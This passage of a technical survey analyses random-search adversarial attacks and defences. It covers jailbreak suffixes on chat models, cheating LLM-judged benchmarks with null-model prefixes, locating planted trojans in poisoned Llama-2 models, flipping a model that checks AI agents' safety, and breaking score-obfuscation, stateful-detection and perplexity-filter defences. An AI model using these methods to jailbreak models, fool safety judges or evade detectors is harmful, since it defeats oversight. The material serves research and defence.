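Andriushchenko and colleagues chose a suffix length of 25 tokens after comparing lengths on Gemma-7B, with 1,000 iterations per search. Both shorter and longer suffixes gave lower success rates and lower log-probabilities for the target token.

They attribute the poor results of longer suffixes to a complex loss landscape, where good suffixes exist but are hard for the search to find. The limit of 1,000 iterations may also have contributed, because it gives each token of a 60-token suffix fewer than half as many trials as each token of a 25-token suffix. A longer run might have narrowed the gap.

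More iterations might not stop very long suffixes from drawing the answer off topic. Suffixes of 60 tokens had the lowest success rate of all the lengths but not the lowest log-probability for the target token, so that log-probability was a worse guide to success at that length. The test covered one model, so 25 tokens may not be the best length for others.

### Judges disagree about what counts as success

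The strongest attacks had high success rates with all four judges that graded them. For ten models with a 100% success rate according to GPT-4, Andriushchenko and colleagues had three other judges grade the same attacks. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the success rate was also 100% for all ten models. It was 86% to 98% with Llama Guard 2, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and 90% to 98% with a simple rule-based judge from Zou and colleagues.

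The judges agree much less about the weaker attacks:

| Test | GPT-4 | Rule-based judge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, second prompt, search and self-transfer | 76% | 16% |
| Llama-2-13B, second prompt, search and self-transfer | 88% | 54% |
| Gemma-7B, main prompt alone | 20% | 46% |
| Gemma-7B, main prompt and search | 84% | 86% |
| R2D2, main prompt alone | 8% | 18% |
| R2D2, main prompt, search and self-transfer | 12% | 12% |

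Neither judge is consistently stricter, and the search's measured effect depends on which judge is used. On Gemma-7B, the search raised the success rate by 64 percentage points according to GPT-4 but only 40 according to the rule-based judge. On R2D2, the success rate fell from 18% to 12% according to the rule-based judge. How much the prompt, the search and the starting point each contributed is therefore less certain than the final success rates.

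The authors also read the answers themselves. They found a significant number of false positives only on Claude 2.1, where GPT-4 gave full marks to answers that copied the requested outline but left the steps blank. The rule-based judge accepted these answers too.

Repeated attempts make such errors more serious. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts one failed answer in 20, and an attacker stops at the first accepted answer. The chance of a false success is 5% with one attempt, 40% with ten and over 99% with 100. The tests on Claude 2.1 allowed up to 100 attempts, while most of the searches needed only one. Andriushchenko and colleagues also note that an answer can correctly earn a grade of 10 without being useful to an attacker.

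### Cheating an automatic judge on purpose

Language models also grade ordinary benchmarks, where a high score can help promote a new model. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested how well someone could cheat with a null model, which returns the same text for every question. On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a reference model. A null model should lose every comparison, and fixed texts that simply praised themselves scored below 1%.

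Zheng and colleagues then wrote a text that confuses the judge about the layout of the material it is grading. They used random search to find a prefix for this text that would raise the judge's average probability of declaring the null model the winner across up to ten instructions from a public dataset. The search did not use the benchmark's own instructions.

| Benchmark and judge | Hand-written text | With random search |
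|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 | 76.8% | 86.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, GPT-4 | 67.2% | 83.0% |
| MT-Bench, GPT-4 (score out of 10) | 7.75 | 9.55 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, Llama-3-8B | 2.9% | 95.4% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, Llama-3-70B | 0.4% | 95.1% |

The highest verified AlpacaEval score for a genuine model at the time was 57.5%. These AlpacaEval figures are corrected for the judge's preference for long answers, and the correction helps the short null response. Without the correction, the search raised the win rate with GPT-4 from 59.5% to 76.9%, a gain of 17 points, compared with 10 points with it.

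With GPT-4 as judge, most of the success came from the hand-written text, and an optimised suffix without that text was ineffective. With the Llama-3 judges, nearly all of the success came from random search. The search ran for 384 steps against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval and 8,192 against the Llama-3 models, so the difference doesn't prove that GPT-4 resists random search better.

The objective also fits the goal better on AlpacaEval than in the attacks on chat models. The judge outputs only the winner's name, so increasing the probability of the attacker's name directly increases the chance of winning.

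Keeping the judge's exact instructions secret offered little protection. With Llama-3-8B as the judge, Zheng and colleagues ran the search on four reworded versions of the instructions, then tested the result on the original, which they hadn't used in the search. The null model still won 92.1% of comparisons.

### Finding planted triggers

Developers can also use random search to look for sabotage in their own models. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest based on an attack on safety training. Developers often train chat models on human ratings of their answers, and a malicious rater can add a secret string to harmful prompts and reward the model for complying. The model then behaves safely until someone appends that string, called a trojan, to a request.

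The organisers poisoned five copies of Llama-2-7B, each with a different trojan, and asked teams to find strings of 5 to 15 tokens that would make the models answer any request harmfully. They supplied a reward model that scores safe answers high and harmful answers low. A team's result was the sum of its average rewards on the five models, so a lower total was better. The contest received 12 valid entries.

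The winning team, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, ran random search on a reduced pool of tokens, because searching the full vocabulary of 32,001 was very inefficient. They chose the pool by comparing the five models' token embeddings, which had started out the same because all the models came from the same base model. The tokens in a trojan occurred unusually often during the poisoned training, so their embeddings should have moved further than most.

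The method worked as follows:

1. **Compare.** Take two of the models, r and s, and compute the distance ‖v_i^r − v_i^s‖₂ between their embeddings of every token i.
2. **Rank.** List the 1,000 tokens with the largest distances. (For model 1, the team used 3,000.)
3. **Intersect.** Repeat this for model r and each of the other three models, and keep only the tokens that appear in all four lists.
4. **Search.** Run random search on strings of five tokens from this pool, changing one token at a time to lower the average reward on a batch of requests.

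The third step separates r's trojan from those of the other models. If a token belongs to the trojan of model s, its embedding has moved in s, so its distance between r and s is large. But it has probably moved little in r and the remaining models, so it is missing from their lists. A token from r's own trojan should appear in all four lists.

This left between 33 and 62 candidate tokens for four of the models and 480 for model 1. A five-token string has 160,000 possible one-token changes with the full vocabulary but only 245 with a pool of 50 tokens, few enough for the search to try nearly all of them.

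After the contest, Andriushchenko and colleagues evaluated the method again, using random search on the selected tokens alone:

| Trigger | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.78 | 2.55 | 2.05 | 3.34 | 1.94 | 12.66 |
| Third place | −5.98 | −5.20 | −4.63 | −4.51 | 0.42 | −19.89 |
| Second place | −5.73 | −6.46 | −4.84 | −4.93 | −7.26 | −29.21 |
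| Random search | −6.30 | −6.98 | −5.52 | −4.70 | −6.73 | −30.22 |
| Planted trojan | −11.96 | −7.20 | −5.76 | −4.93 | −7.63 | −37.48 |

The official margin was wider (−33.41 against −29.70 for second place) because the winning entry also used gradients to choose tokens for models 1 and 4.

The choice of tokens seems to have mattered more than the search method. The runner-up also compared embeddings, but ranked token combinations by how differently the models represented them, without running the reward model on each one. Its total was only about one point from the winner's. The third-placed team used a genetic algorithm with help from GCG and didn't compare embeddings. Most of its deficit comes from model 5, where its string had little effect.

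The method has practical limits as a defence, since developers will rarely have several copies of a model with different trojans. The organisers also poisoned 25% of the training data to make the trojans strong. Rando and colleagues note that 5% is enough for such an attack, and a trojan planted with less poisoned data may leave fainter traces in the embeddings.

A successful search also doesn't prove that anyone poisoned the model. The winning team used gradients to find a string for model 4 that shared no tokens with the planted trojan and produced more harmful answers. Random search also finds harmful suffixes for ordinary chat models, so a developer would need other evidence, such as the unusual embeddings, to tell a trojan from a general weakness.

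### Random guessing as a baseline

Even unoptimised strings can change a model's behaviour. When the organisers of the trojan contest tried random strings on the five models, the total reward fell from about 12.6 to 4.2. A comparison with random text is therefore needed to measure how much an attack's search adds.

The RandomToken baseline in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, which draws a fresh suffix at every attempt instead of improving the last one, provides one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

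1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 0.001, this is 63% after 1,000 attempts. If all 1,000 fail, the next attempt still has only a 0.1% chance.

*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of random search that keeps the best suffix found so far but redraws all ten tokens each time, so it returns the best of n independent guesses.

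*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* studies how robustness changes with model size, so it avoids attacks as specialised as the one by Andriushchenko and colleagues. Using the same attack on every model makes the results easier to compare. Adapting the prompt to each model exposes that model's weaknesses better, but it makes a ranking of models less reliable because some of the differences may come from the effort put into each prompt.

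### Tests on newer models

I have found no published test of plain random search on a chat model from 2025 or 2026. The 2024 success rates are therefore poor evidence about current models, whose safety training and other protections may differ.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) found that GCG did about as well, and sometimes better, on a Qwen model when it chose replacement tokens at random instead of by gradient. This suggests that attacks without gradients remain useful.

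*FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) comes closest to testing random search on a new commercial model. The model, Jev, is used for decisions such as sorting documents or checking whether an AI agent has acted safely. It returns a probability for each possible answer and writes no text. The attack adds a suffix to the document and searches for one that makes the wrong answer more likely. Unlike random search, it keeps the 16 best suffixes and creates 64 altered versions of them in each round.

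The suffixes had at most 32 tokens and couldn't contain words that name the subject of the question, so the correct answer stayed the same. The attack reversed 58 of 180 correct answers. A search of 2,000 queries took about two minutes. Standard injected instructions, which didn't adapt to Jev's answers, changed no answers in 10,240 paired tests.

Liu and colleagues also searched for suffixes that work on many documents, scoring each candidate by its average effect on ten documents. Across ten datasets, these suffixes changed the answer on 43% of documents not used in the search, and one of them changed 90% to 100% of answers on five other datasets with different questions. Surprisingly, the shared suffixes did better than the search on individual documents, which succeeded on about a third of its targets. Averaging over ten documents may give the search a clearer signal, because a change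 that has no effect on one document can still improve the score on another.

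## Defences that change what a query reveals (2019-2026)

Random search depends on the scores that a model returns, so a defender can interfere with the search without changing the model. Providers can add noise, return misleading scores, look for streams of near-identical queries, or withhold the scores. These defences make adversarial examples harder to find but do not remove them, and each has drawbacks for honest users.

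### How noise misleads the search

Suppose a proposal truly lowers the loss by Δ, and every reading of the loss has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The search compares one reading of the current input with one reading of the proposal. The difference between two such readings has a standard deviation of √2σ, so the worse input wins with probability

Φ(−Δ/(√2σ)),

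where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For Δ = σ/2, this is 36%. Averaging 16 readings of each input divides σ by 4 and cuts the error rate to 8%, but the search then needs 16 times as many queries. Large improvements hardly suffer, since for Δ = 3σ a single pair of readings is wrong less than 2% of the time.

The calculation assumes a fresh reading of the current input for each comparison. Random search normally compares proposals with its stored best score, so one reading that is low by chance can block later improvements. If 100 proposals in a row leave the true loss unchanged, the lowest of their readings will still be about 2.5σ below it. A real improvement of σ/2 then has only about a 2% chance of acceptance, compared with 64% against a fresh reading. Querying the current input again each time solves this problem but doubles the number of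 queries.

Language models can produce such noise without any deliberate defence. Andriushchenko and colleagues sent the same query to GPT-4 Turbo 1,000 times and got varying log-probabilities. Their attack still succeeded on nearly all requests, presumably because many of the improvements were large compared with the noise.

### Adding noise to the input

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation ν to every value of every picture before the model classifies it. This means the provider doesn't have to decide which queries are suspicious.

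They prove that the chance of a wrong accept-or-reject decision is at most

2L₀ν√d / |h|,

where d is the number of values in the picture, h is the true change in the loss, and L₀ is the most that the loss can change per unit of distance. The formula suggests that noise works best when it is large compared with the attacker's steps. But it is an upper limit on the attacker's errors, and a defender needs a lower one. It can also exceed 100%, in which case it rules nothing out. For an l∞ square that covers a share p of the picture, the limit is at least ν/(ε√p). With ν = 0.02, ε = 0.05 and p = 0.1, this is 126%.

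The experiments are more informative. Qin and colleagues ran the Square Attack against noise of ν = 0.02 with a limit of 10,000 queries, and let the attacker average several readings of each picture. These are the attack's failure rates:

| Readings per picture | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.1% | 35.3% |
| 5 | 16.2% | 20.0% |
| 10 | 12.1% | 17.1% |

Averaging ten readings per picture at least halved the attack's failure rate, even though the total number of queries stayed the same and the attack could therefore try only about 1,000 different pictures.

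Because the noise enters before the network, averaging gives the mean score of many slightly different pictures, not the score of the exact picture. The attacker therefore optimises a smoothed version of the loss. Qin and colleagues conclude that averaging has limited value. However, the Square Attack had already beaten post-averaging, a defence that deliberately returns such a mean, so smoothing alone may not be much of an obstacle.

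An attacker can also take larger steps, which change the loss more and make the noise matter less. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, reported that small noise neutralised most query attacks with little loss of accuracy. Qin and colleagues argue that such results overestimate how well small noise works because they ignore attackers who take larger steps. With noise of 0.01, the gradient-estimation attack NES succeeded on almost all CIFAR-10 images once its steps were as large as the noise. But steps that are too large make an attack less efficient. The Square Attack needed twice as many queries when its starting squares grew from 30% to 50% of the picture.

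In their main comparison, Qin and colleagues tuned both the step size and the number of readings in the attacker's favour. Adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples, served as one of the alternatives:

| Defence | CIFAR-10: accuracy without attack | CIFAR-10: attack failures | ImageNet: accuracy without attack | ImageNet: attack failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6% | 2.0% | 74.9% | 0.0% |
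| Noise, ν = 0.02 | 93.6% | 11.6% | 73.0% | 10.1% |
| Noise, ν = 0.05, after training on noisy pictures | 92.4% | 37.8% | 71.2% | 14.6% |
| Adversarial training | 89.5% | 49.9% | 61.6% | 15.9% |
| Adversarial training and noise, ν = 0.05 | 87.4% | 73.0% | 58.2% | 38.6% |

Noise alone stopped only about a tenth of the attacks. It lowered accuracy on unattacked images by 3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 1.9 on ImageNet, and it can make the model classify the same image differently from one query to the next. Noise was more useful when added to adversarial training, which had itself lowered accuracy much more than the noise did.

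### Scores that point the wrong way

A provider can avoid random answers by changing the scores according to a fixed rule and leaving the predicted label alone. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, divided the range of the margin loss into intervals and reversed the scores within each one. Their defence, AAA, uses intervals of length τ = 6, measured in logits. In its linear version, a true loss ℓ between 0 and 6 becomes

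6 − ℓ.

Suppose the current picture has a true loss of 5, which AAA reports as 1. A useful square lowers the true loss to 4, but the attack rejects it because the reported loss rises to 2. The attack accepts a harmful square that raises the true loss to 5.5, because AAA reports 0.5. The true loss climbs towards 6, and the search gets stuck there unless one proposal is strong enough to change the label. A search that starts above 6 gets stuck in the same way. If its true loss falls from 6.5 to 5.9, the reported loss drops from 11.5 to 0.1, and almost any further reduction in the true loss then raises the reported loss.

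Reversing the scores could badly distort the confidence that users see, so AAA adjusts the logits to produce both a misleading margin and a realistic top probability. It takes the realistic probability from temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a constant chosen to make confidence match accuracy on past data.

Chen and colleagues measured robust accuracy after a Square Attack with 2,500 queries:

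| Network and l∞ budget | No defence | Random noise | Adversarial training | AAA, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.1% | 49.2% | 67.4% | 80.6% |
| WideResNet-50, ImageNet, 4/255 | 9.3% | 50.5% | 51.1% | 62.5% |

AAA did best on both, with no loss of ordinary accuracy. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell slightly, from 3.5 to 2.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10. Computing time per picture rose by about 14%.

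But an attacker who suspects the trick can reverse the attack and look for higher scores. Chen and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 100 queries, and the linear version's robust accuracy fell from 81.4% to 57.3%. They then replaced the straight lines with a sine wave, so the reported loss rises in some places and falls in others. This version kept 76.4% robust accuracy under the reversed attack and 78.3% under the ordinary one. However, 100 queries are too few to show that the defence holds, because the undefended network still had 39.4% robust accuracy after 100 queries and almost none after 2,500.

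Chen and colleagues don't claim that AAA makes a model more robust in the worst case. They warn that it would improve a model's AutoAttack result "in an undesirable manner", which is another instance of the gradient masking problem.

### Dashed lines

Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, broke both versions of AAA with a small change to the Square Attack. Their attack lowers the reported loss until 23 proposals in a row bring no improvement, then raises it until progress stalls again, and keeps alternating. This works because AAA misleads the search in only one direction at a time.

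Their own defence, DLD, switches between two rules within each interval. With their settings, a true loss ℓ between 0 and 6 becomes either

1.8 + 0.7ℓ (upper line) or 1.8 − 0.3ℓ (lower line).

The interval consists of 50 narrow strips that use the two lines alternately. Here are some true losses and the values that each defence would report, leaving out AAA's confidence adjustment:

| True loss | AAA, linear | DLD |
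|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| 4.9 | 1.1 | 5.23 |
| 4.7 | 1.3 | 0.39 |
| 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.20 |
| 1.0 | 5.0 | 2.50 |

A search that minimises the reported loss gets stuck at a true loss of 5.0, because every smaller positive loss has a higher reported value. If it switches to maximising, it may move to 4.7 and then to 4.9, where DLD reports 5.23. From there, only pictures with a higher true loss have a higher reported loss, so maximising now raises the true loss. Against AAA's linear version, maximising would have steadily lowered the true loss from 5.0 to 1.0.

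Fu and colleagues tested the defences on 1,000 ImageNet pictures that the network had classified correctly, with ε = 0.05 and 2,500 queries. They changed the Square Attack's acceptance rule in three ways. The table gives the share of pictures that WideResNet-50 still classified correctly:

| Acceptance rule | No defence | Noise, ν = 0.02 | AAA, linear | AAA, sine | DLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
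| Keep only improvements | 1.6% | 53.3% | 73.4% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
| Reverse direction when stuck | 5.9% | 55.7% | 22.2% | 36.8% | 71.9% |
| Keep half of the worse proposals | 36.4% | 53.1% | 70.8% | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Simulated annealing | 58.1% | 56.2% | 61.9% | 55.9% | 60.9% |

Simulated annealing accepts worse proposals often at first and rarely later. It was the most successful rule against DLD, but the defended model still classified 60.9% of images correctly. Fu and colleagues treat this result as DLD's worst case.

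In this worst case, DLD added only 2.8 percentage points, since the undefended network in the first column kept 58.1% under the same rule. The annealing rule is a weak attack. It starts at a temperature of 25, at which it accepts a proposal that raises the loss by 5 logits 82% of the time, so the early search is close to random. It still fooled the undefended network on about 42% of pictures, and DLD could prevent few of these errors because it changes only the scores, which the attack barely uses.

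A stronger attack on DLD seems possible, because the values from its two lines don't overlap. In the interval from 0 to 6, the lower line gives values below 1.8 and the upper line gives values above 1.8. An attacker who knows the settings can therefore tell which line DLD used and undo the calculation. For example, a reported loss of 0.30 must come from the lower line, so the true loss is (1.8 − 0.30)/0.3 = 5. None of the four acceptance rules tests this inversion. DLD's protection therefore depends on keeping secret the length of the interval and the height at which the lines meet.

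(A version of DLD that chooses the line at random has another weakness. The attacker can repeat a query until both values appear. If each line has a 50% chance, this takes three queries on average, although Fu and colleagues give five.)

Fu and colleagues also prove a limit on how often the ordinary attack can succeed against the random version. Suppose no proposal can change the true loss by more than 0.5, the original picture has a margin of at least 6, and the two lines are equally likely. The attack then succeeds at most 0.5¹¹ of the time, or about 0.05%, even with unlimited queries. In the experiment, it succeeded on about 30% of pictures, so the assumptions must often fail. This isn't surprising, because the first squares are large and a picture may start with a margin below 6.

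DLD keeps every predicted label and needs almost no extra computation, but it makes the scores much less useful. If only two classes are plausible, reporting a true margin of 5.0 as 0.30 lowers the confidence from 99.3% to 57.4%. A doctor or driver-assistance system that acts only on confident predictions would treat the image differently as a result.

### Confusing the gradient

AAA and DLD change the margin without considering which changes to the picture would affect it. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, used the network's own gradients to choose misleading scores. Write f for the true loss and f̃ for the loss that the attacker calculates from the returned probabilities. Their defence, GCD, tries to minimise

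⟨∇f, ∇f̃⟩,

the inner product of the two gradients, while keeping the returned probabilities close to the real ones. The product is lowest when the gradients point in opposite directions. GCD solves an approximate version of this problem for every query, then restores the original label if the new scores have changed it.

For very small random steps, the attacker makes a wrong decision about θ/180° of the time, where θ is the angle between the two gradients. Javeri and colleagues measured average angles between 24.5° and 84.4° on ten ImageNet pictures, many of them near 50°. At 50°, about 28% of decisions would be wrong. But any angle below 90° still leads the attacker downhill on average, so GCD slows the search more than it reverses it. The calculation becomes unreliable for large squares because the gradient can change across them.

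Javeri and colleagues allowed 1,000 queries per picture and an l∞ budget of 0.05. The Square Attack had these success rates:

| Defence | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ViT-B/16, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 97.9% |
| AAA, sine | 43.4% | 26.7% |
| GCD | 30.7% | 33.8% |

GCD was better on the convolutional network and AAA on the transformer. On CIFAR-10, the successful attacks against GCD needed 11 queries on average, compared with 112 without a defence, so most succeeded almost immediately, before misleading scores could have much effect. The attack's random starting pattern and first large squares can change a label by chance, and GCD can't prevent this because it leaves the labels unchanged.

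The adaptive attacks on ViT-B/16 are a weak test of GCD. One averages the outputs from ten queries of each image, but GCD always gives the same output for the same image, so the extra queries reveal nothing. The other reverses direction when progress stalls, much like Fu and colleagues' attack on AAA. The two attacks fooled the network on 24.0% and 30.1% of images, respectively, while the ordinary Square Attack fooled it on 33.8%. Because both did worse than the original, they provide little evidence of how GCD would fare against an attack designed for it.

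GCD increases computing time by about 15% and changes the probabilities more than its rivals do. Adding up the absolute changes to all the probabilities gives 0.58 on average for GCD, 0.28 for AAA and 0.11 for input noise. A change of 0.58 could turn a 90% to 10% prediction into one of 61% to 39%. (Javeri and colleagues set the limit at 0.5, so the final corrections to the scores presumably push some of them past it.)

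Neither AAA, DLD nor GCD protects against an attack that reads only labels, or one that builds its adversarial examples on another model.

### Recognising the stream of queries

The similarity of its queries can also help reveal a random search attack, since ordinary users rarely send thousands of nearly identical pictures. Near the end of a 10,000-query Square Attack on a 224 × 224 pixel picture, each proposal changes a 3 × 3 pixel square. Two proposals made from the same current picture therefore differ in at most 18 of 50,176 pixels.

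Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector on this idea. It works as follows:

1. **Encode.** A neural network converts each picture into a short list of numbers, with similar lists for pictures that look alike.
2. **Store.** The service keeps these lists for each user for a limited time.
3. **Compare.** For each new query, it finds the k most similar earlier ones and averages their distances from it.
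4. **Flag.** If the average is below a threshold, the service treats the query as part of an attack and cancels the account.

The encoder is needed because a small rotation or shift can greatly change the distance between two pictures' pixel values, even though the pictures still look the same. Storing short lists also takes less space than storing the pictures and raises fewer privacy concerns.

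The detector can be useful without stopping an attacker permanently. If the attacker loses an account with each detection, and each account requires a credit card or a phone number, an attack that triggers hundreds of detections becomes expensive. Chen, Carlini and Wagner designed their system for services that return only labels. They suggest that services returning scores may be harder to protect because attacks on them need fewer queries.

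*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) replaced the encoder with hashes, short codes that a one-way function computes from samples of the picture. Changing a sample changes its hash completely, but changing a small square of the picture affects only a few samples, so most of the hashes stay the same. Blacklight flags a query if it shares enough hashes with an earlier one. Looking up a hash takes about the same time however many queries are stored, which makes the method practical for large services.

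Li and colleagues tested Blacklight on five attacks, including Parsimonious, the block-based attack that searches the corners of the l∞ box. Blacklight detected most of them after two to six queries. The exception was the Boundary Attack, which starts from a different picture and took up to about 40 queries to detect.

Early detection isn't enough if the attacker can continue from another account. The 2019 detector clears its history after each detection, so it flagged fewer than 2% of an attack's queries in Li and colleagues' tests. Blacklight flagged more than 90% of the queries for every attack except Boundary. When the service refused to answer flagged queries, persistent attackers never succeeded against Blacklight, but succeeded 78% to 100% of the time against the 2019 detector.

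*Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) reports that adaptive attackers have since weakened these detectors by making their queries less alike. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) adds that adjusting the threshold to catch these attackers causes more false alarms.

Even a low rate of false alarms can affect many honest users. Chen, Carlini and Wagner set their threshold to flag 0.1% of the training pictures. At that rate, a user who sends 1,000 pictures has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, and a service that handles a million pictures a day would flag about 1,000 of them. Training pictures are also more varied than many real streams of queries. Someone who uploads video frames or several edits of one photograph will look much more like an attacker.

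The service must also keep a record of past queries, which raises storage costs and privacy concerns. Li and colleagues suggest deleting the records every day or two, but an attacker could then spread the queries over a longer period.

For language models, similarity between queries is weaker evidence of an attack. A suffix search sends the same prompt thousands of times with a few tokens changed, but a company sorting customer emails may also send the same long instructions thousands of times. Li and colleagues left text to future work.

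### Withholding log-probabilities

A language-model provider can also withhold the log-probabilities that random search uses. The attacker could instead send the same prompt many times and count how often the target token comes first, but this works poorly at the start of a search. A token with a log-probability of −12 begins about one answer in 163,000, and one with a log-probability of −11 begins about one in 60,000. An attacker who can read log-probabilities sees this improvement after one query, while counting would take hundreds of thousands.

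Counting becomes feasible once the target token is common. If a change raises the token's probability from 0.2 to 0.3, 100 answers for each version are enough to identify the better one about 95% of the time. By then, however, the attacker could often get the desired answer by repeating the query.

Some services return log-probabilities only for the most likely tokens. If the target token isn't on the list, the attacker knows only that its probability is no higher than that of the last token listed. Many suffixes then look equally bad, and the search has no signal to follow until one of them brings the target onto the list. A good hand-written prompt can put the target there from the start.

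OpenAI's logit-bias parameter once offered a way around this limit. Users can add a number b to a token's logit to make the model use the token more or less often. If the token's original probability is p, its new probability p′ satisfies

p′/(1 − p′) = e^b · p/(1 − p).

In the earlier film review example, suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.0001, too low to appear on the list. A bias of 10 multiplies its odds by about 22,000 and raises its probability to 0.69. The service would then report the new log-probability, and the user could calculate the original one from the formula. OpenAI later changed the parameter so that it still affects which tokens the model writes but not the reported log-probabilities. Honest users lost only the ability to see the parameter's effect on those numbers.

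Withholding log-probabilities altogether is worse for users, who can no longer see whether a model was 51% or 99% sure of a yes-or-no answer, or send uncertain cases to a person. For some products, such as the decision model Jev, the probabilities are the main output.

Hiding a model's output scores doesn't stop attacks that don't use them, such as those on the Claude models. An attacker may also find a suffix on an open model and try it on a closed one.

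### Filtering improbable text

Random search on a suffix usually produces text that nobody would write, so a provider can reject prompts that contain very unlikely sequences of tokens. Boreiko and colleagues proposed a way to measure this with an N-gram model, which predicts each token from the N − 1 tokens before it by counting how often they occur together in a large collection of text. For N = 2, the perplexity of a text with n tokens is

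exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(w_i | w_{i−1})).

Perplexity is 20 if every token has a one-in-20 probability given the token before it, and a million if every probability is one in a million. A provider picks a threshold that nearly all ordinary text stays below. Because the method only counts pairs of tokens, it works the same for every language model, and anyone can look up which pairs made a text suspicious.

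How well the filter detects a suffix depends heavily on how much text it scores at once. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 20, followed by a 25-token suffix with a perplexity of a million. The whole text has a perplexity of only 26, which would hardly stand out. Scoring short stretches separately would expose the suffix, but each extra stretch is another chance to flag an honest user by mistake.

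Random search can easily adapt to such a filter if the attacker has a similar table of counts. The attacker checks each proposal locally and sends only those that pass, so rejected proposals use no queries. If one random replacement in 50 passes, the search draws about 50 candidates per query, which takes very little computation. The main difficulty is that the tokens that pass may include fewer that help the attack.

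Boreiko and colleagues adapted several attacks to their filter before comparing them. Success rates on safety-trained models were lower than earlier papers had reported, so the filter made attacks harder. Attacks that search over individual tokens did better than attacks in which another language model writes the text, even though model-written text is more fluent. The successful searches relied on rare token pairs that still passed the filter.

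A text filter does not stop a fluent hand-written prompt, which was enough on its own to jailbreak some of the 2024 models. It is also likely to flag some honest users more often than others. Program code, chemical names, spelling mistakes and languages that are rare in the text collection all contain unusual token pairs, so a threshold that flags one ordinary English prompt in 1,000 could flag a much larger share of prompts from programmers or speakers of those languages.
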